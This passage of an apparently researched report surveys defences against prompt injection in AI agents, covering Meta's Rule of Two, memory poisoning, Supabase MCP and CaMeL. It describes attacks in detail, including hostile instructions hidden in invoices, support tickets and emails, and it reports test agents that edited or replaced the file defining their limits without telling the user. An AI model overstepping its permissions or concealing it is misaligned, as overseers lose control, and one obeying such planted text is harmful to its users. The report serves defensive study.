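| Internal coding agent | [A] | A filter admits only data by trusted authors, and people review what it wrongly blocks | Outside documentation and bug reports |

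The ban on composed addresses would have stopped EchoLeak, where Copilot wrote private data into an address. The travel assistant can still browse, but the attacker can't choose an address that contains the user's data. In his notes on *Agents Rule of Two*, the security researcher Michael Bargury likes this approach because it limits what a tool accepts without removing the tool.

The third version of Email-Bot is the only one that still works as a general email assistant, but one of its two variants protects the user better than the other. A person who reads each draft could stop both the theft of private mail and the phishing messages to the user's friends that Meta mentions as a possible attack. A list of trusted recipients would stop only the theft, because it would presumably include those friends.

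The coding agent is the only example designed to change important systems with little supervision, and its safety depends on the filter. Bargury doubts that a filter can establish who wrote a piece of code, because programmers don't sign most of their commits, the recorded changes in a project's history.

An agent may also change its combination partway through a session. Meta's example is an agent that starts with [A] and [C] so that it can use the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. The web text stays in its context, so from then on it has [A] and [B]. Meta omits the details for brevity. Blocking communication would stop the agent from leaking what it finds, but a hijacked agent could still damage the internal systems if it could write to them, so the switch must also remove write access.

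### Untrusted input and the power to act

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm even without private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without [B] can write to and communicate with systems freely, but only if those systems don't matter to its user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

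The reply answers Willison's objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because the designer has to know which systems are sensitive. Cline's issue bot seemed to have little sensitive access, yet it could reach the publishing tokens. A designer therefore has to work out what an agent can reach before deciding whether it has [B].

Ayzenberg's definition also concerns harm to the agent's user. A hijacked research browser could still submit junk to other people's websites, and Meta lists spam among the threats the rule doesn't address.

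### One inbox with two kinds of mail

Bargury calls it "the BIG problem" that Meta treats spam as untrusted data and the inbox as private data, although both are in the same place. An inbox can contain both a password-reset message and a hostile email, and an assistant that reads the inbox reads both. It therefore has [A] and [B] from the start, and the designer can limit only [C].

A list of trusted senders doesn't keep out every hostile message. An attacker who takes over a friend's account can write from a trusted address, and an honest friend can forward a hostile message. The list also excludes much of the mail people want help with. Meta doesn't explain how Email-Bot would verify senders or handle forwarded text.

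### Agents that need all three

Another complaint is that useful agents tend to need all three properties. A customer service assistant, for example, reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts and issues refunds. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a post from the security company Sophos, that the agents companies already deploy often combine private data, untrusted content and external communication.

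Meta concedes that some uses people want don't fit the rule, such as background work where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It is researching oversight agents that could give approval instead. But Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat most of the classifiers they tested, so it is hard to call a model reliable as an overseer yet. Human approval can fail too, because people sometimes confirm a warning without reading it.

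Chromium's experience suggests that a rule like this can be worth having despite its drawbacks. Chromium's security team writes that insisting on the rule keeps developers from shipping features. The browser still breaks the rule in places. On Windows, its networking code is in C++, handles data from anyone on the internet and runs outside a sandbox by default. The developers track such violations, reduce them over time and try above all to avoid new ones. A company whose agents already have all three properties could do the same.

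### Memory that outlasts a session

The rule applies within a session because a fresh context contains none of the attacker's text. But many assistants save notes about the user and load them into later sessions. An agent could read a hostile email in one session, when it can't send anything, and save a false note. It could then load that note in a later session, when it has access to private data and can act. Each session would obey the rule if the designer counted the note as the agent's own trusted data.

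*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single email could have this effect. The tests used a real mail server and mixed the hostile email with harmless ones. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false information, didn't reveal this in its reply to the user, and behaved differently in a new session because of it. The attacker couldn't question the target agent or revise the email after sending it, but could practise beforehand on a similar agent.

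The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and the model Sonnet 4.6. It still worked against several kinds of defence, including filters on incoming text.

HackMyClaw's mostly casual senders failed against OpenClaw running a different model, but their goal probably mattered too. They wanted the assistant to send a secrets file to a stranger, which looks wrong in a way that remembering a fact from an email, a normal part of an assistant's job, does not. Later in the contest, Irarrázaval also deleted the assistant's memory before it checked its mail, so a planted note would not have lasted.

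A planted note can also stay dormant until the user discusses a sensitive topic. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses one crafted email to put such a note into an agent's memory.

Bargury had asked whether [C] includes changes to the agent's own stored state, and Zhang and colleagues' results are a good reason to think it should. An agent that reads strangers' email and has access to private data would then need approval to save notes. A designer could instead let it save notes without approval and treat every session that loads them as having [A], but then one note from a stranger's email would restrict every later session that loads it. A separate memory for sessions with untrusted input would keep such notes out of other sessions, though the assistant would sometimes seem forgetful.

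### The same gap between agents

Untrusted text can also pass from one agent to another. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) builds a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. One reads email, one checks invoices, one approves payments, one makes them, and a coordinator manages the others and the bank's list of payees. Considered alone, each agent obeys the Rule of Two. The email agent, for example, can read suppliers' messages but has no access to the firm's records or its bank.

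To check the whole team, Alhindi drew a graph of how text can travel between the agents. Let *R*(*U*) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, and *R*(*P*) the set that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if

some agent in *R*(*U*) ∩ *R*(*P*) can change state or communicate externally.

All four other agents met this condition. Email text could reach the coordinator through the invoice agent, and the approval and payment agents through a shared ledger.

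Alhindi then sent the team an invoice from the supplier's usual address, with a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank account. The instruction reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those the coordinator changed the account. No money went to the attacker, because the invoices had already been approved with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one. A filter for trusted senders would have let the invoice through, because it came from the supplier's usual address.

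The team fixed this by replacing the email agent with an ordinary program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and discards the rest. In 40 further runs, none of the instruction reached a model and no account changed. Chromium's developers use a similar method when they convert a complicated file into a simple format before a privileged program reads it. The method works for invoices because the team needs only a few fixed fields, but an agent that summarises a customer's complaint has to read the customer's words.

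Meta describes the Rule of Two as a supplement to least privilege, and another of Alhindi's experiments gives a reason to use both. On 249 attack cases from the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could call every function. When an operating-system kernel limited the agent to the functions each task needed, the rate fell to 7%. Alhindi also applied the equivalence assumption literally by replacing the model with a script that did everything the attacker wanted. The script succeeded in 248 cases with every function and in 67 with the limited set.

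These limits came from the benchmark's solutions, so they were tighter than most developers could set in advance. Even so, about half of the attacks that still fooled the model used the payment function the agent needed to pay the user's bill, but named the attacker as the recipient.

### Removing one property on demand

Some products let the user decide when the risk justifies giving up a property. OpenAI's Atlas browser launched in October 2025 with a "logged out mode", in which the agent can browse and act without the user's credentials. This removes much of [B], and Willison called the mode very smart.

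Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits [C]. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for a small group of people who face advanced threats, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

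OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page, lists what changes:

- ChatGPT reads saved copies of web pages and makes no live requests to websites.
- It may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web.
- Deep research and agent mode, which carry out longer tasks, are off.
- It can't download files, and code written in its Canvas editor can't use the network.

On personal accounts, the mode also blocks connections to outside services that conflict with these protections. In larger organisations, administrators decide which apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to enable write actions whose effects an attacker might see, since even a change to a shared document can reveal data to the attacker.

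Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approved of the mode because it blocks data theft with deterministic controls, which a clever injection can't influence. He also thought its existence implied that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. The mode removes much of what makes ChatGPT an agent, and OpenAI doesn't recommend it for everyone.

OpenAI says that an injection in an uploaded file or a saved web page can still distort an answer, and that data could leak through enabled apps or newly discovered techniques. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that Check Point researchers had found a Lockdown Mode bypass, which OpenAI then patched.

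The mode also leaves memory on and doesn't restrict network access in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Personal users can turn the mode off for a single chat. In principle, ChatGPT could save a note planted by an attacker during a locked chat and use it later in an unlocked one. A user who wants to prevent this has to manage memory separately.

### Inventory

- Who could write to the agent's inputs: anyone who can write to a source it reads, if it has [A]. Otherwise, only trusted authors and anyone who gets text past the filter.
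- What the agent was permitted to do: use any two of the three properties in a session, or all three under supervision.
- What an attacker obtained or could obtain: false answers from an agent with [A] and [B], or misuse of unimportant systems through one with [A] and [C]. Saved notes or other agents can restore the missing property. In tests, a planted note affected a later session in 71% to 88% of cases.
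- How that compares with what the rule predicts: the equivalence assumption predicts that the attacker gets whatever the agent may do, and the Rule of Two makes that less harmful. The prediction is too low if the designer examines each session or agent separately and overlooks what passes between them.

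## Database agents: tying permissions to the person being served

In 2025 the AI security company General Analysis showed how a customer could steal a business's secrets by filing a support ticket. It set up a fictional business for the demonstration, using real software. The business kept its data with Supabase, which hosts databases, and its developer used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent reached the database through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that uses a common standard to connect language models to outside tools. This server would run any database query the model wrote.

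The ticket contained instructions for the agent. When the developer asked to see the latest ticket, the agent read the instructions, looked up a table of secret access tokens and wrote the tokens into the ticket's conversation, where the customer could read them. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, calls this an incident. But according to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), nobody had reported a real leak of this kind from a Supabase customer by September 2025.

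The agent had all three properties that should not be combined under Meta's Rule of Two. Removing one would have stopped the theft, and so would limiting the agent to the authority the customer already had.

### The gap between the customer and the agent

Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out what each party could do:

| Party | Authority in the database |
|---|---|
| Customer | Create his own ticket and messages |
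| Human support agent | Read and answer tickets, but not open sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent | Run any query on any table |

The database enforced the first two limits through row-level security, rules that decide which rows an account may read or change. The agent logged in with the service_role key, which is exempt from those rules by design. Supabase objects that MCP does not bypass row-level security, and in a sense that is right, because MCP left the rules in force and the exemption came from the agent's key.

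Let *A* be everything the agent can do and *W* everything the writer of the ticket can do without it. By hijacking the agent, the writer gains

*A* \ *W*

which means whatever is in *A* but not in *W*. In the demonstration that was nearly the whole database. If the agent had held only the customer's authority, as David C's rule on privileges requires, the difference would have been empty and the same hijack would have gained him nothing.

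Giving the AI agent the support agent's role would have protected the tokens, but not necessarily the other customers. A support agent can presumably read every ticket, so one customer could have made the AI agent copy another customer's messages into his own conversation.

Supabase first wrapped query results in warnings not to follow instructions inside them, and experimented with classifiers. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase's documentation now advises developers to keep the server away from live data and never to offer it to customers, because it runs with the developer's permissions. For developers who must connect it to real data, the documentation recommends read-only mode. That mode would have blocked the write into the ticket, but the agent could still have read the tokens.

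### Broad credentials are common

*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers for databases. The setup instructions for 207 of them (81.5%) called for more authority than the server's code appeared to need. Forty-seven explicitly called for full administrative control, though 31 of those servers contained only commands to read and add rows. The instructions for one server specified an all-powerful account to read three tables of metadata.

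Few servers distinguish between users, either. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a protocol that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes some organisations that share one token among all employees, so every action appears in the logs under the same identity.

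Ma and colleagues built a program that gives each server a maximum permission level (read, write or administer) and blocks any query that exceeds that level before it reaches the database. The program adds 28 microseconds to an average query and lowers median throughput by 13.6%. Limiting the Supabase agent to read-only queries this way would have had the same effect as Supabase's own read-only mode. The program restricts the kind of query a server can run, but not whose rows the query returns.

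### From a login to a filtered query

To limit the rows, the system has to know whom the agent is serving, and it can't learn this from the model. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, describe a system for managing hotels that works this out separately. Many hotels share one database, and each hotel is a tenant, meaning a customer whose data the others must not see. The design has three steps:

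1. The user logs in to an identity provider, a separate service that issues a token listing the hotels this user may access. The service signs the token cryptographically, so any change to the list makes the signature invalid.
2. The tool server checks the signature and takes the list from the token alone. It ignores anything the model writes about who the user is. The agent never holds the database password.
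3. The database, or a module through which every query passes, adds the list to each query as a condition.

Suppose the table of reservations has four rows:

| Hotel | Guest | Room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amal | 12 |
| 1 | Ben | 14 |
| 2 | Chen | 3 |
| 2 | Dana | 7 |

The user manages hotel 1, and a hostile text has persuaded the model to fetch the guests of hotel 2. The model proposes this query:

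```sql
SELECT guest, room FROM reservations
WHERE hotel = 2;
```

The database actually runs this one:

```sql
SELECT guest, room FROM reservations
WHERE hotel IN (1) AND (hotel = 2);
```

No row satisfies both conditions, so the model gets nothing. Other wordings don't help it:

| Condition the model proposes | Condition the database applies | Guests returned |
|---|---|---|
| None | hotel IN (1) | Amal, Ben |
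| hotel = 2 | hotel IN (1) AND (hotel = 2) | None |
| hotel = 1 OR hotel = 2 | hotel IN (1) AND (hotel = 1 OR hotel = 2) | Amal, Ben |

The last row needs its brackets because SQL evaluates AND before OR. Without them, the database would return everything that satisfies "hotel = 2", and the model would get all four guests.

In the hotel system, the model calls narrow tools, such as one that lists reservations, instead of writing whole queries. A filter can still let through another hotel's data if a query combines two tables. The hotels share a guest register, so a booking at hotel 1 may point to a guest record that hotel 2 created. In the worst case Baig and colleagues found, 15.72% of rows in one table pointed to another tenant's record, and every such record they inspected included a name and a telephone number. The filter therefore has to cover every table in the query.

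The filter is strongest inside the database, where the tool server's account has no direct access to the tables and a query that skips the filter fails. If the filter is in the application, the account can still read everything, and any code that connects without using the filter exposes every tenant's data. The live hotel system uses the weaker application filter because changing the production database needs separate approval.

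### An attacker who controls the agent completely

Baig and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic deputy", a variant of Hardy's confused deputy. Such a deputy has authority over more resources than the request needs and chooses which to use, with no guarantee that it chooses correctly. It also receives instructions and data through a single channel.

Their adversary controls every tool call the agent makes, including the arguments. He can also send forged requests to the tool server, log in as a user with limited access and read all the agent's results. He can't forge the identity provider's signature, get the database password, or run or change code on the server. This is the strongest form of the equivalence assumption, with *p* set to one.

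Let *E*(*u*) be the set of tenants that user *u* may access, and σ any sequence of tool calls in that user's session. The guarantee is

Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(*t*), for all *t* in *E*(*u*)

Whatever calls the attacker chooses, every row returned belongs to a tenant the user may access. This holds because the list of tenants comes only from the signed token, no tool accepts an argument that could widen it, and every query on every table filters by that list.

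Baig and colleagues describe this as a conditional argument, not a machine-checked proof. It holds if all data passes through the filter, the identity provider lists the right tenants, nobody changes the list while a connection is open, and no connection passes from one user to the next with the old list attached. They suspect a well-meaning programmer is most likely to break the last condition, because reusing connections makes a system faster.

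They also ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. The simulated user could access three hotels and was working on one. In the most revealing trials, the user's message plausibly asked for another hotel's figures as well, to make a comparison. Baig and colleagues counted any row from another hotel as a leak:

| Tool the agent had | Trials | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a hotel number and checks that the user may access that hotel | 41 | 26 |
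| The same, with an instruction never to fetch another hotel's data | 33 | 0 |
| Takes no hotel number | 56 | 12, none through the tool |

When the tool accepted a hotel number, it served all 26 agents that asked. The other 15 trials used three GPT-5.6 models, which declined to ask. The instruction also prevented every leak in 33 trials, but that result is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 10%. When the tool no longer accepted a hotel number, agents could not make the request, however often they tried.

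The 12 remaining leaks came from agents that could also run commands on the computer. The test recorded which hotel was permitted in an ordinary file, and these agents edited or replaced that file without telling the user. Eleven ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one on GPT-5.4 mini. The live system uses signed tokens instead of a file, and its server rejected all seven kinds of missing, altered or forged credential that Baig and colleagues sent it. The trials are still a strong argument for storing whatever defines an agent's limits where the agent can't edit or replace it.

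The experiment tested a stricter limit than the guarantee sets. All three hotels belonged to *E*(*u*), so the guarantee allows each of the 26 reads that leaked through the tool. Removing the hotel number prevented these leaks because the test session was also tied to a single hotel. The guarantee alone would let a hijacked agent read data from every hotel a portfolio manager oversees while the manager was asking about one. A designer who wants to prevent this has to let the user choose the hotel outside the model, for example from a menu, and limit the session to that choice.

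Isolation slowed the live system, mostly for avoidable reasons. A query for three hotels took 452 milliseconds instead of 65, and a missing index accounted for about nine-tenths of the difference. Somewhere between 10 and 15 hotels, the database stopped using the right index and the query time jumped from about one second to ten. The safer design, which puts the filter inside the database, was faster in this case, taking about 1.5 seconds for 20 hotels. Opening a new connection for every request to keep users separate added another 638 milliseconds over a remote link.

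### Whether success rates still matter

Baig and colleagues call studies of injection success "orthogonal" to their guarantee. A defence that survives total control of the agent, they argue, is no stronger for evidence that control is hard to get. To see how far this goes, split the damage *D* into *D*₁, the harm from reading other tenants' data, and *D*₂, everything else a hijacked agent could do. The expected loss is

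*p* × (*D*₁ + *D*₂)

The argument is correct for *D*₁, because isolation reduces it to zero and *p* then makes no difference to that part of the loss. But *D*₂ remains, because an agent that works for hotel 1 could still send hotel 1's guest list to a stranger if it has a tool for sending. The expected loss from that depends on how often attacks succeed.

The success rate also matters if the isolation has an undiscovered flaw. If *g* is the chance of a flaw the attacker can use, the expected loss from other tenants' data is *p* × *g* × *D*₁, and a model that resists attacks reduces that loss. In the hotel trials, Claude Opus 5 could edit the same file, and in many of them it had the same ability to run commands, but it never altered the file.

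That kind of resistance is hard to rely on, though, because it varies between models. In trials with blatant injections and a tool that took a hotel number, Claude leaked in none of 26 and the GPT-5.6 models in none of 30, but GPT-5.4 mini leaked in 18 of 36 and Gemini in 27 of 36. A company that switched from Claude to Gemini could therefore start leaking data without changing its own code.

### Permitting a tool and permitting a use of it

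Besides the hotel number, an agent supplies arguments that determine who receives an email or how much money moves, and a rule about database rows doesn't cover those. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined how three toolkits for building agents treat such arguments: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

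All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks whether a particular call is acceptable with the values the model filled in. A shop may trust a clerk to issue refunds without trusting him to send $10,000 to a stranger. Permission to use a refund tool likewise needs to come with a check of the amount and recipient on every call. Checking the format is not enough, because the attacker's account number is as well formed as the customer's.

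Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the consequence with a fixed call to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's default code executed the call against a mock payment system, and a companion demonstration reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex. The evidence for Stripe's toolkit comes from reading its public source code, and Stripe's servers may make further checks.

The paper doesn't report how often the toolkits execute such calls, but a rate would add little because ordinary code treats the same call the same way each time. Models vary in how often they produce such calls. In a related test of 27 models, 12 cheaper models attempted the attacker's action 60% of the time on average, and 15 flagship models did so 19% of the time. The test measured attempts in a sandbox, so these figures are not breach rates.

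Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks each call against rules that the operator wrote beforehand. The rules list the permitted tools and recipients, set a maximum amount, and require a unique key for each payment so that it can't run twice. ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacker that could revise after each refusal. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a small control test. The prepared attempts had exposed a bug in an early version. It accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number" because the test for exceeding the maximum came out false.

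Rules like these are also needed when an agent must do something its user can't. A customer can't grant himself a refund, so a service agent with only the customer's authority couldn't grant one either. The business has to give the agent some extra authority and limit it with a cap like the one in OpenAI's refund example.

### Permissions for a single task

An operator who writes rules in advance has to allow for every task the agent might get. Several research tools are designed to narrow the agent's permissions to the current task.

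*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules from the user's request. In the paper's example, the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to send a summary of recent emails over Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy has to expand. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name. Another email then tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger.

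Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A logic solver, which is ordinary software, checks whether this holds. The change for the Slack name passes. Permission to forward mail would enlarge the set, so it needs approval even if the hostile email has manipulated the model that writes the policies.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permission groups that services such as Gmail already define for OAuth. It works out the smallest set of groups a task needs and asks the user to approve it, much as a phone asks before an app uses the camera. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) hide risky tools from the model until a trusted step, such as the user confirming a recipient, authorises their use.

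None of these tools fully handles an attack that leaves the agent's choice of tool alone but changes an argument, like the redirected payments in Alhindi's kernel experiment. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses this case by tracking where data came from, as CaMeL does more thoroughly. If the user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a certain bill, ToolFence checks that the account number came from that bill.

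| Tool | Measured security | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB | Little change in completed tasks; 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval |
| MiniScope | Blocks any call outside the approved groups | 1–6% more time; confirmation rate of 18–60% in simulated use of Gmail |
| Risk-aware gating | No injected calls to hidden risky tools on the researchers' own benchmark | Tasks that needed those tools still succeeded, but someone has to label every tool's risk |
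| ToolFence | Attack success fell from 21.2% to 0% on AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max | 2.0 percentage points fewer tasks completed; 1.63 times the running time |

The logic solver contributes less to Progent's best-known figure than it seems to. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approves every request, so an attack failed only if the model writing the policies, which also reads untrusted text, did not propose the harmful permission. The attacks came from fixed sets, and Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading results from such sets can be. When a person reviewed each expansion of permissions, Progent's attack success rate fell to zero, but that person has to distinguish Alice's request from the stranger's when both arrived by email.

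The lost utility varies with the task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reran Progent with handwritten policies and Claude Sonnet 4.6. No attack succeeded, and under attack the agent completed 88.5% of office tasks but only 59.7% of banking tasks. Without a figure for the unprotected agent, it is unclear how much of that shortfall Progent caused. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of approved payees lowered completion of banking tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. The list added no security on that benchmark, since both models tested had resisted every attack without help.

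Writing good policies automatically is also still hard. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions a task needed and granted others it didn't, so telling the models to be stricter would not fix the problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate these tools, and suggests measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

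### A user's authority turned against the user

User-scoped credentials keep the agent's user out of other people's data, but they don't protect that user from other people whose text the agent reads. When the manager of hotel 1 asks an agent to read guests' notes, the agent has the manager's authority, while each note's author could see only their own booking. The difference *A* \ *W* is therefore no longer empty. A guest who hijacks the agent can reach whatever the manager can, and the filter allows those reads because the records belong to hotel 1.

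EchoLeak worked this way too, since Copilot had only the employee's access. Limiting the agent to the guest's permissions while it reads his note would prevent this kind of attack, but the agent then couldn't compare the note with other bookings, which may be what the manager wanted.

Per-task permissions reduce the remaining risk, since an agent that is only summarising notes needs no tool for sending mail. They can't remove it when the task requires the agent to read a stranger's text and take a consequential action. Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope doesn't stop misuse within an approved group, and Iyer and Babu say the same of a tool that the user has properly authorised. ToolFence checks where an account number came from, but even that check would presumably pass if the user pointed the agent to a bill that a fraudster had written.

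### Inventory

- Who could write to the agent's inputs: in the Supabase demonstration, any customer who could file a ticket. In the hotel system, the user and anyone whose text the agent retrieves, such as guests who leave notes.
- What the agent was permitted to do: in the demonstration, run any query on any table. With user-scoped credentials, read only the data of tenants the user may access, and use whatever other tools the task allows.
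- What an attacker obtained or could obtain: in the demonstration, a table of secret tokens and potentially the whole database, with no known victim. With user-scoped credentials, nothing beyond the user's own access, unless the agent can alter the credential, as 12 of 56 test agents did with an editable file.
- How that compares with what the rule predicts: the rule predicts the theft in the demonstration. For an agent with user-scoped credentials, it predicts that users gain nothing by hijacking their own agent, while a third party whose text the agent reads gains everything the user allowed it to do.

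## CaMeL: separating what the agent plans from what it reads

Per-task permissions leave an agent exposed when it has to read a stranger's text and act on a detail in it, such as an account number or an email address. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL for such tasks and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They assume that hostile text may hijack any model that reads it. CaMeL therefore uses one model to plan without seeing the text and a second model, which cannot act, to read it.

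### Two models and an interpreter

Willison (2023) proposed this split in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and controls the tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing what they contain.

Debenedetti and colleagues found a weakness in this design. If the privileged model asks for Bob's email address, hostile text can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The document meant for Bob then goes to the attacker, although the plan hasn't changed. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledged the flaw and welcomed the remedy of tracking where every value came from.

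Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It keeps the results away from the privileged model.
3. When the program needs a detail from free text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model, which has to answer in a fixed format, such as an email address.
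4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

If the program computes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, the labels combine:

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

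If Bob and Ana may both read a file but only Bob may read an email, a summary of the two can therefore go to Bob but not to Ana. Security researchers call this kind of tracking information-flow control and have worked on it since the 1970s. CaMeL's interpreter records the sources of every argument, while Hardy's compiler had no record of whose authority applied to a file name.

### Sending Bob his document

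Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he asked for in his last email. Bob's email quotes an older message from a supplier, who has hidden an instruction in it. The privileged model knows nothing about that and writes a program like this:

```python
email = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
wanted = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Which file does Bob want, and at which address?",
    email, output_schema=FileAndAddress)
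document = get_file(wanted.filename)
send_email(recipient=wanted.address,
           subject="The document you asked for",
           attachment=document)
```

The hidden instruction makes the quarantined model return the supplier's address. When the program reaches its last line, the interpreter has these values:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| email | Bob's message, with the supplier's text in it | User, Bob |
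| wanted.filename, "budget.xlsx" | The email, through the quarantined model | User, Bob |
| wanted.address, the supplier's | The email, through the quarantined model | User, Bob |
| document | The user's files, and the email that determined which file | User, Bob |
| subject | The program | Anyone |

Suppose the policy for sending email requires that the recipient is in the user's contacts and is allowed to read everything in the message. The supplier may well be in the contacts, but he isn't allowed to read the budget, so the interpreter stops the call, or asks the user to approve it if the developer has chosen that option. Without the hidden instruction, the address would be Bob's and the interpreter would send the email without asking for approval.

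The supplier can't make the agent delete mail or search for passwords either, because no line of the program does those things. He could change the file name, but under this policy Bob would only receive a different file that he already has permission to read.

### Tasks solved and attacks stopped

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) lists 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals in AgentDojo. Each attack places hostile text in something the agent reads during a user's task. Pairing every task with every goal from the same setting gives 949 cases. Many studies use a smaller set of 629 cases, the number given in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025).

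Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL's own evaluation but don't say which version of the CaMeL paper it comes from. Later researchers reran CaMeL with other models and mostly got lower completion rates when its policies were on. The table uses results from *Trident* (2026), *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), all for tasks without an attack.

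| Source | Models and tasks | No defence | CaMeL without policies | CaMeL with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trident* | GPT-4.1, all 97 tasks | 82.5% | Not tested | 42.3% |
| *Trident* | Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 97 tasks | 86.6% | Not tested | 46.4% |
| *Language-Based Agent Control* | Four models from 2026, 21 Slack tasks | Not given | 62–81% | 19–29% |
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2, 16 banking tasks | Not given | 66.7% | 37.5% |

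*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of the released code completed 29 of the 97 tasks (29.9%), a lower figure than *Trident* reports. None of the 629 attacks in that test succeeded.

The policies account for much of the lost utility, and they stop few AgentDojo attacks beyond those that separating the two models already stops. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 banking cases, the program for the user's task would never contain the call the attacker needs. On GPT-5.2, 1 of 240 attacks succeeded with the policies off, and none of 231 succeeded with them on.

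The policies still matter. In the other 47 cases, the program could contain a call that an attacker might misuse, and adaptive attackers like those in *The Attacker Moves Second* might succeed where AgentDojo's fixed attacks failed. A program can also give an attacker control, as happened in the one successful attack on GPT-5.2. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named.

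According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's own evaluation recorded two successful attacks. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document, and the attacker had changed the document. CaMeL's designers consider this outside the threats it addresses. The other was an artefact of the scoring, which counted a hotel review quoted word for word as a successful attack.

AgentDojo's attacks have also become too weak to test strong models. In *Trident*, they succeeded 34.1% of the time against undefended GPT-4.1 and never against undefended Sonnet 4.5, so they can't show whether a strong model needs CaMeL.

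CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. *Kairos* (2026) cites almost the same figures from the CaMeL paper. In *Trident*, the price per run rose from 1.2 to 3.4 cents with GPT-4.1, and from 5.3 to 7.6 cents with Sonnet 4.5. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's results, because the privileged model writes the code that handles those results before the tools run.

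### What an attacker can still do

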